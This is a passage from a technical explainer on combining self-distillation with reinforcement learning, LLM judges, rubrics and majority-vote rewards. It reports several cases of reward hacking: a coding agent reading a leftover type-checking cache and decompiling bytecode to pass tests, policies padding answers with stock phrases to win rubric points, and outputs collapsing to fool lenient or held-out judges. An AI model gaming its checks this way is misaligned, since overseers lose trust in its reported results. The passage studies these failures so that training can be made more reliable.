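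Other methods use different criteria for reducing the teacher's influence. *RELAY* (2026) removes the teacher once the distillation loss has almost stopped falling. In *Guide, Then Let Go* (2026), keeping the teacher throughout training held the student near the teacher's level, while students whose teacher was removed went on to exceed that level in all three environments. *GIFT* (2026) keeps the full distillation weight but applies it to fewer and fewer tokens.

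### Opposite choices about failed responses

SDPG distils only on responses that pass, whereas GAD-RL distils only in groups where no response has come close to a perfect score. Several other methods give each response just one signal. According to *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026), SRPO trains on correct responses with GRPO and on failed ones with self-distillation. *I-SDPO* (2026) makes the choice for a whole group at a time, using the self-teacher when every response fails and, as Wang and colleagues describe it, GRPO when at least one succeeds.

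With such a division, no token receives both signals, so the policy learns the self-teacher's errors on hard problems and the verifier's errors on the rest. This uses the self-teacher where GRPO provides no signal, but failed responses are also where Hossain and colleagues found the greatest dependence on the hidden solution. SDPG's choice of passing responses is safer but probably less useful, since they have less to correct.

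### One stage after the other

Developers can also run the two methods in sequence, so that only one signal trains the model at each stage. The later stage can undo what the model learned in the earlier one, and errors from the later stage are more likely to remain in the final model.

Distilling first can give reinforcement learning more varied responses to choose from. *PaperGym* (2026), on writing research plans, found a consistent advantage for distilling first. Entropy rose during self-distillation, then fell during GRPO as the policy settled on high-reward responses. But the benefit does not always last. *Stage-1 Controls the Entropy Regime, Not the Outcome* (2026) compared three ways of preparing a 7-billion-parameter vision model for GRPO, using 1,000 to 2,000 examples. The distilled version was initially more likely to solve a problem within several attempts, but this advantage was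 gone after GRPO, and all three versions reached 53% to 54%.

If the outcome reward is applied after self-distillation, it can correct the teacher's mistakes only where the policy still produces alternatives. For example, if the policy has stopped writing "wait" and reconsidering its answers, GRPO has no successful reconsiderations to reinforce.

The reverse order makes sense when the policy must supply its own feedback. In *PR-OPD* (2026), the policy writes lessons from its completed attempts, and GRPO comes first because the policy has to learn the task before it can explain its mistakes. *SD-Search* (2026) similarly adds its distillation loss only after 50 steps, since early rollouts contain few well-formed search queries. *Search-E1* (2026) alternates rounds of GRPO, which finds new behaviours, with rounds of self-distillation, which consolidates the successful ones.

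*GLM-5* (2026) puts distillation last for another reason. Training on one objective after another had weakened the model's earlier skills, so the developers used checkpoints from the earlier stages as teachers, each on prompts from its own training set. This is ordinary on-policy distillation, with one response per prompt. No verifier checks the result in this stage, so errors caused by the earlier rewards can carry over to the final model.

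### A hint at the point of the mistake

Long coding sessions show especially clearly why it helps to combine the two signals. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how Cursor, the company behind the code editor of the same name, trained a coding agent whose rollouts can span hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the agent calls a tool that does not exist, receives an error, and then makes hundreds of valid calls and finishes the task, the mistake barely affects the final reward. If the rollout has a positive advantage, GRPO-style training reinforces the bad call along with everything else.

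Cursor corrects such mistakes in four steps:

1. It picks out the turn where the agent could have behaved better.
2. It inserts a short hint into the context at that point, such as a reminder listing the available tools.
3. The same model, now with the hint, computes its token probabilities for that turn. The probability of the wrong tool falls and that of a valid one rises.
4. A KL loss moves the student, which does not see the hint, towards these probabilities for that turn only.

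The usual reinforcement learning objective still covers the whole rollout, so outside the chosen turn the policy is trained only on the outcome reward. At the chosen turn, the distillation loss is added, and the result depends on the relative weights of the two losses, which Cursor does not give. The method only makes sense if the hint usually has more influence there than the outcome reward, so at those turns the policy learns the errors of whoever or whatever chose the turn and wrote the hint.

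This design avoids two problems of showing the self-teacher a full solution. The self-teacher doesn't have to find the mistake, which Maniparambil and colleagues identified as the hard part. A reminder about tools also probably repeats information already in the student's context, so the student can learn to act on it without guessing at anything hidden. Limiting the update to one turn also avoids disrupting sound work in the other turns. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that distilling over whole responses interfered with valid reasoning before the error, reduced diversity and led to late collapse.

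Related methods have more explicit rules about where in a rollout to distil. *STEPS* (2026) has an annotator mark the key steps in correct rollouts and the errors in incorrect ones, distils on at most 25% of the tokens during an early phase, and then continues with GRPO alone. *SWE-Ladder* (2026) divides bug fixing into finding the fault, reproducing it and writing the patch. It applies GRPO to the whole rollout but distils on only one of these subtasks at a time.

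Cursor used its hints for coding style and communication as well as tool errors. It has not published a comparison with and without the hints, so their contribution to Composer 2.5 is unknown. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, the outcome reward covered the brevity and elegance of the output as well as test results.

The hints did not prevent the agent from exploiting its tests. In one type of task, Cursor deleted a feature from a codebase and rewarded the agent for rebuilding it. The agent once recovered the deleted function's signature from a leftover type-checking cache, and in another case it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party interface. Cursor found these workarounds with separate monitoring tools.

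## Feedback from judges, rubrics and the model itself

Most of the combined methods used a reference answer or a test suite to limit the damage a self-teacher could do. Essays, contract reviews and illustrations have neither, so developers usually have a language model assess the response. This *judge* may be a separate model or the policy itself.

### How a judgement enters training

In the simplest arrangement, the judge reads the prompt and the response and writes a verdict or a score, which GRPO treats like any other reward. A score from one to five produces many ties, so some developers use the judge's token probabilities instead. Stapf, Acuaviva Huertos and colleagues (2026), in *World Model Self-Distillation*, trained a video generator to act out short instructions, such as opening a truck door. A vision-language model assessed whether each video completed the task, and the reward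 was

log P("yes") − log P("no").

If the judge assigns 90% probability to "yes" and 10% to "no", the reward is 2.20. The reward has no upper limit, and raising "yes" from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.31, slightly more than raising it from 50% to 90%. The generator can therefore gain as much by slightly raising an already high probability as by improving a doubtful video. Stapf and colleagues warn that optimising this reward alone can lead to hacking, such as objects that appear or vanish. They added a second reward for physical plausibility and kept the generator close to a teacher that was given a detailed description of the action.

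A *rubric* divides the judgement into criteria, each worth a set number of points. The judge decides which criteria a response meets, and the trainer uses the total points as the reward. The verdicts are more detailed than a single score, but GRPO still gives every token of the response the same advantage.

Judges can also score individual steps, as in the film-trailer experiments, or write a critique. To train on a critique, the trainer puts it in a self-teacher's prompt, as in SDPO.

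### Gaining points without improving

Suppose a user asks why a web page loads slowly, and the cause is oversized images. The rubric gives four points for naming the cause and two each for explaining how to confirm it, discussing the risks of the fix and considering other causes. Response A says only that the images are too large. Response B adds: "You can confirm this by testing. Any change carries some risk, and other causes are possible." Response C wrongly blames the server and adds the same sentences. A lenient judge gives credit for every topic mentioned:

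| Response | Cause | Confirmation | Risks | Other causes | Total | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: right cause | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | −1.07 |
| B: right cause, stock sentences | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 10 | +1.34 |
| C: wrong cause, stock sentences | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | −0.27 |

B's extra sentences give the user no information, yet they add six points, and the policy can attach them to any answer. Training discourages A more than C, although A is right and C is wrong. Counting the other criteria only when the cause is right would put A above C, but B would still gain its six points.

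*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a real system that automatically rewrote the prompts of agents reviewing contracts. The judge favoured certain keywords, and the optimiser rewrote the prompt so that the agent surrounded every explanation with standard phrases full of them. The share of explanations the judge accepted rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent identified defects no more precisely than before. The system changed only prompts, not model weights, but it was optimising for a judge's score, as a policy does in training.

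Judges can fail more crudely. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted on average 80.6% of responses that were only a single symbol or a generic opening phrase, while OpenAI's o1 accepted 6.0%. In one training run against a judge with this weakness, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

A better judge does not correct a bad rubric. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with medical rubrics in which a weak judge gave credit for criteria that responses had not met, and these errors rose from 39% to 65% of newly credited criteria during training. A strong judge showed no such trend, but judges that compared the responses without the rubric still preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of prompts. Rubrics can still be useful. In another study, training with a checklist judge produced better policies than training with specialised reward models, although the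 reward models were more accurate on a standard benchmark.

### An agent that judges its own steps

*StraTA* (Xue, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses the policy as its own judge. Its agents act in text-based environments such as ALFWorld, a simulated household, and WebShop, an online shop. An agent first writes a short plan, then follows it. After each rollout, the same model rereads the whole attempt and flags every step that neither followed the plan nor contributed to success. Each flagged step loses 0.1 from its reward, while success is worth at most 1. The flags earn no reward, so training does not directly encourage the model to judge its own steps leniently.

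To check the agent's flags, Xue and colleagues had GPT-5.5 judge the steps of 200 rollouts from the start of training and 200 from step 50. The agent's agreement with GPT-5.5 rose from 72.6% to 90.1%. Part of this increase came from a change in the share of bad steps. The published figures imply that GPT-5.5 judged about 62% of steps bad at the start and 31% at step 50, so always guessing the more common verdict would have scored 62% and then 69%. The agent also became better at telling bad steps from sound ones. It found 89% of the bad steps at step 50, up from 74%, and wrongly flagged about 9% of the sound steps, down from about 30%. However, no person checked GPT-5.5's verdicts.

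Xue and colleagues argue that the small weight keeps self-judgement from overriding the outcome reward. This is true when some rollouts succeed and others fail. Suppose the agent flags half the steps. If half the rollouts succeed, a flag changes a step's advantage by about 0.2. If every rollout under a plan fails, the rewards differ only by the 0.1 penalty (ignoring penalties for length and format), and dividing by the standard deviation raises the difference to 2.0. Self-judgement then determines the whole update, as the reward model did in HERO's all-fail groups.

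The table shows the success rates of a 3-billion-parameter agent for different penalties.

| Penalty per flagged step | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.9% | 64.6% |
| 0.01 | 84.5% | 73.3% |
| 0.1 | 88.6% | 73.4% |
| 1.0 | 87.1% | 61.8% |

Self-judgement helped on WebShop, except when the penalty was as large as the reward for success. On ALFWorld, the results followed no clear pattern, and the differences may be noise.

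### A judge that did not generalise

Wahi reports much less encouraging figures for a judge that rated code quality from 1 to 5. With a prompt tuned on 15 directories, the judge gave exactly the reference score for 80% of them (12 of 15). With the same prompt, it did so for 51.9% of the full set (28 of 54). If its answers on the tuning set did not change, it matched only 41% of the other directories (16 of 39).

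Senior engineers scored the 15 tuning directories, but a language model tuned to agree with them scored the other 39, so the two sets differ in the source of their labels as well as in whether the judge was tuned on them. The judge may have overfitted the small tuning sample, the model's labels may differ from those the engineers would have given, or both. Exact agreement on a five-point scale is also a strict test, and the judge's scores were off by 0.57 points on average. StraTA's agent only had to decide whether to flag a step, so its 90.1% is not directly comparable.

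Exact agreement fell from 46.3% to 42.6% over four rounds of changes to the judge's instructions, which included tighter definitions and caps on the score for known defects. Asking for the explanation before the score then raised it to 51.9%. When the score comes first, the judge writes its explanation to justify a number it has already given. The gain is five directories, or three compared with the original prompt, so it needs confirmation on a larger set.

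The judge also erred consistently in one direction. It rated one library 4 out of 5 and praised its error handling as defensive, even though the code contained production passwords and silently discarded every error. A policy trained against this judge could learn to write code with these flaws.

### Interpreting a failure before learning from it

A program's failure message is more reliable than a judge's opinion, but it may reveal little about the decision that caused the failure. In one task from *Learning with Rare Success but Rich Feedback via Reflection-Enhanced Self-Distillation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the model writes a program that reads a tape of coloured symbols and accepts it if it contains a pattern such as BRBR. Suppose the program wrongly rejects GBRBR and the message reports this. Although the message is accurate, a self-teacher given only this message might make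 rejection less probable everywhere, including at the end of the tape, where it is correct.

Their method, RESD, therefore has the model interpret the failure before the self-teacher scores the attempt:

1. The model reads its failed attempt and the message, and writes a *reflection* on the likely cause and how to avoid it.
2. It adds any new general lesson to a *playbook*, which it keeps throughout training. Later reflections mark each entry as helpful, harmful or neutral, and the trainer deletes entries that do at least as much harm as good.
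3. The self-teacher scores the original attempt with the message, the reflection, the playbook and any saved solution in its prompt.

In a BRBR example, the first program referred to a state that did not exist. The second passed 84% of the tests but rejected tapes that began with another symbol. The fix proposed in the second reflection was to skip such symbols. The next program scored 96%, but the tests exposed a new mistake caused by the fix, an infinite loop when the tape ran out. After another reflection, the fourth program passed every test.

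The table shows the share of new problems solved. One of the SDPO variants also learns from the model's own passing responses. The bouncing-ball tasks require a physics simulation, and the financial task requires labeling figures in company filings.

| Task | Before training | SDPO | SDPO, also using passes | RESD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tape programs | 0.4% | 1.0% | 0.6% | 35.8% |
| Bouncing balls, easy | 0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 4.3% |
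| Bouncing balls, medium | 1.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 7.3% |
| Financial labels | 39.3% | 40.9% | 50.3% | 53.7% |

The setup put SDPO at a disadvantage because it allowed only one response per prompt at a time, so when a response failed, there was no group to supply a solution. But RESD is meant for that situation, and its lead on the tape programs is very large. Removing the reflections lowered the average share of tests passed on that task from 77.0% to 51.4%, and removing the playbook lowered it to 60.7%. On the financial task, where the model already succeeded fairly often, no single component changed the result by more than two points.

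RESD also improved faster than GRPO at first, using one attempt per prompt where GRPO used eight. This comparison excludes the text the model writes for its reflections and playbook. On the easier bouncing-ball task, RESD's performance declined after about step 60, and Zhang and colleagues suggest switching to GRPO once successes are common.

### Learning from critiques of images

The same idea works for image generators, which remove noise from an image in many small steps. *UniEvo-VL* (Wu, Xing et al., 2026) used a fixed Qwen-VL model to criticise pictures by Qwen-Image-2512. If the prompt specified two red cups and the picture showed three, the critic pointed this out and a language model wrote a new prompt stressing that there should be exactly two cups. A slowly updated copy of the generator received the new prompt and acted as the teacher. The student received only the original prompt,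 and training moved its denoising steps towards the teacher's.

An optional check generated a second picture from the new prompt and kept the example only if the critic accepted it. Wu and colleagues also tried GPT-5.6-Luna as an outside critic, without this check. GenEval and GenEval2 test whether a picture contains the right objects, colours and positions. The last column measures how accurately the picture renders text.

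| Critic | GenEval (0–1) | GenEval2 (0–100) | Text (0–1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.747 | 32.6 | 0.771 |
| Qwen-VL | 0.808 | 32.4 | 0.761 |
| Qwen-VL with check | 0.818 | 35.1 | 0.790 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0.882 | 35.5 | 0.775 |

Without the check, training with Qwen-VL improved only GenEval. Luna did much better on GenEval, mainly on positions, but hardly improved text. The untrained model's GenEval2 score varied by about a point between runs, so the smallest differences mean little. A newer generator, Qwen-Image-2.1, improved far more on GenEval2, from 13.3 to 40.4 on average over three runs, though it started well below the older generator.

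When the untrained generator could revise its picture once after a critique, its GenEval2 score rose from 31.9 to 42.5. The trained generator scored 35.1 without a critique, so training captured about 30% of that gain. On GenEval, training captured about 90% of the gain.

The gains came on prompts the original model had handled badly, while scores on the easier prompts fell by one to four points out of 100. Wu and colleagues note that their method trains only on pictures the critic rejected, so it does little to reinforce good ones. But they also sorted the prompts by the original model's scores, which depended partly on luck, so some of the gains and losses would probably have appeared without any training.

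### Training on the majority vote

A model can also supply its own reference answers, without labels or a judge, by answering a question several times and treating the most common answer as correct. Gupta and Joshi report that this method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.9% to 40.2%, although the model may have seen the problems before.

Voting helps when correct answers agree and wrong ones are scattered. Suppose the policy gives the right answer to one question 40% of the time and no wrong answer more than 10% of the time. The right answer nearly always wins a large vote, and training can raise its probability towards 100%. On a second question, the policy gives the right answer 30% of the time and the same wrong one 40% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins that vote, so training pushes the right answer's probability towards zero. Average accuracy on the two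 questions rises from 35% towards 50%, but the policy loses its ability to solve the second one.

Real runs show a similar pattern. Across three models in one study, 21.6% of problems became unsolvable and only 0.7% became solvable, while average accuracy stayed flat or rose.

At the start of another experiment, the majority answer was correct for only 37% of questions, yet 92% of the rewards were correct. Rewards can be mostly correct even when the policy is learning a wrong answer. If ten answers to a question are all wrong, and two are 17 while the other eight all differ, the vote selects 17. Eight of the ten rewards are correct, because those eight wrong answers receive zero. But the two answers of 17 have an advantage of +2.0 each and the others −0.5, so the policy learns to repeat 17.

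Over longer runs, a policy can learn to give answers that agree with each other whether or not they are correct. A policy that answered "0" to every question would always agree with itself and earn the full reward. Gupta and Joshi cite a run in which reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% within 260 steps while the training reward kept rising. In another run, the policy's accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%. When researchers trained on large collections of problems, every reward they tested that came from the model itself eventually led to collapse.

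A little outside checking prevents much of this. When a formal proof checker had to confirm the majority answer, average accuracy was 35.40%, compared with 35.56% for training with the true answers. Labelling 20% of the problems also prevented a collapse when the researchers chose which problems to label, but labelling a random 20% did not help.

### Training the judge

Developers usually train judges with GRPO or a variant, rewarding a judge for choosing the response that people preferred, whatever reasoning the judge gives. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (Hong, Yu et al., 2026) uses the reasons annotators write for their choices. The student judge sees two responses and writes an assessment. A copy of the judge that also sees the annotator's reason acts as the self-teacher and scores the assessment token by token.

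The signal was strongest where the judge chose its criteria. Passages that named and defined criteria made up 16.7% of the tokens but 44.4% of the divergence between student and self-teacher. In one example, the student assigned a probability of 83% to originality as a criterion for judging a story. The annotator had stressed verifiable facts, so the self-teacher spread its probability over several alternatives, including correctness.

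Hong and colleagues suspect that the student memorises a particular wording when the self-teacher becomes very certain of one criterion. They therefore measure how much the reason reduces the entropy (uncertainty) of the next-token prediction and leave out the 70% of positions where entropy falls the most. The table shows accuracy for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge.

| Test | Dr. GRPO | Self-distillation | With positions left out |
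|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 74.1% | 76.7% | 80.5% |
| Factuality | 71.8% | 78.5% | 79.2% |
| Focus | 80.0% | 86.3% | 85.7% |
| Mathematics (RewardBench 2) | 87.4% | 81.4% | 84.2% |
| Average of both benchmarks | 80.3% | 80.2% | 82.5% |

Self-distillation was better where the choice of criteria matters and worse on one of the two mathematics tests, where the criterion is obvious. Overall, it beat Dr. GRPO only when training left out some positions. Leaving out 30% or 50% of them gave averages of 80.6% and 80.7%, so most of the gain appeared only at 70%. The researchers compared these settings on the same benchmarks they used for the main results.

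Each judge picked the best of eight pieces of creative writing in a knockout tournament, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared the winners with reference texts. The Dr. GRPO judge's winners beat the references 55.6% of the time, and the best self-distilled judge's winners did so 63.2% of the time. No policy was trained against these judges, so they were tested on ordinary responses but not on responses from a policy that has learned their weaknesses. The method also depends on annotators giving specific reasons, since vague ones don't indicate which criterion mattered.

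### When the policy and judge make the same mistakes

Suppose a policy answers 70 of 100 questions correctly, and 20 of its 30 wrong answers come from misconceptions that its judge shares. The judge passes all 20. It is right 90% of the time on the other answers, so it passes 63 of the correct ones and one of the remaining ten wrong ones. Its J, the share of correct answers it passes minus the share of wrong answers it passes, is 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A judge that was right 90% of the time on all the answers, and whose mistakes were independent of the policy's, would have a J of 0.80. On answers from a model without these misconceptions, both judges would have a J of 0.80.

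Misconceptions that the judge shares with the model being trained are also the hardest to train away. If every attempt at a question contains the same one, the judge passes them all, so the attempts receive equal rewards and give GRPO no training signal.

Shared weights make this overlap likely, but separate models can overlap too, because developers train them on similar text. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges provided only about as much information as two independent ones. If nine judges were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right 98% of the time, but most of that improvement disappears when they make the same mistakes. Luna did better than Qwen-VL in the image experiments, perhaps because its mistakes differ from those of the generator's own model family, or perhaps because it is a better critic.

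Human labels can expose shared mistakes if people label the policy's own responses. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring a judge's error rates on these responses at the start and end of training. Human reasoning also makes an automatic judge more accurate. In the work on natural-language feedback, Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge whether 49 critiques were sound. It was right 73.5% of the time on its own and 91.8% of the time when it compared the critiques' main points with a person's critique. The cheaper GPT-5 mini improved from 49.0% to 85.7%.

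But human labels miss exploits that are rare and flaws that annotators overlook. If a person inspected 200 rollouts and found no cheating, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5%. The labels can also be wrong. In one of Wahi's systems, a software error recorded some contracts as compliant when the reviewer had written that they were not. The optimiser then deleted correct tax rules from the agent's prompt to match the false labels.

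A held-out evaluator, one that plays no part in training, can detect exploits that work only on the training judge, but not those that also work on it. Gupta and Joshi describe policies that, after training against reasoning judges, also fooled the stronger judge meant to provide the true score. These policies reached an 89.6% win rate on a creative-writing benchmark.

Researchers can test such checks by planting known biases in a judge. In one experiment, policies learned to exploit six of eight planted biases after 68 to 478 training steps. An auditing agent flagged all six runs without seeing the judge, but it might have missed a bias that it shared with the judge.
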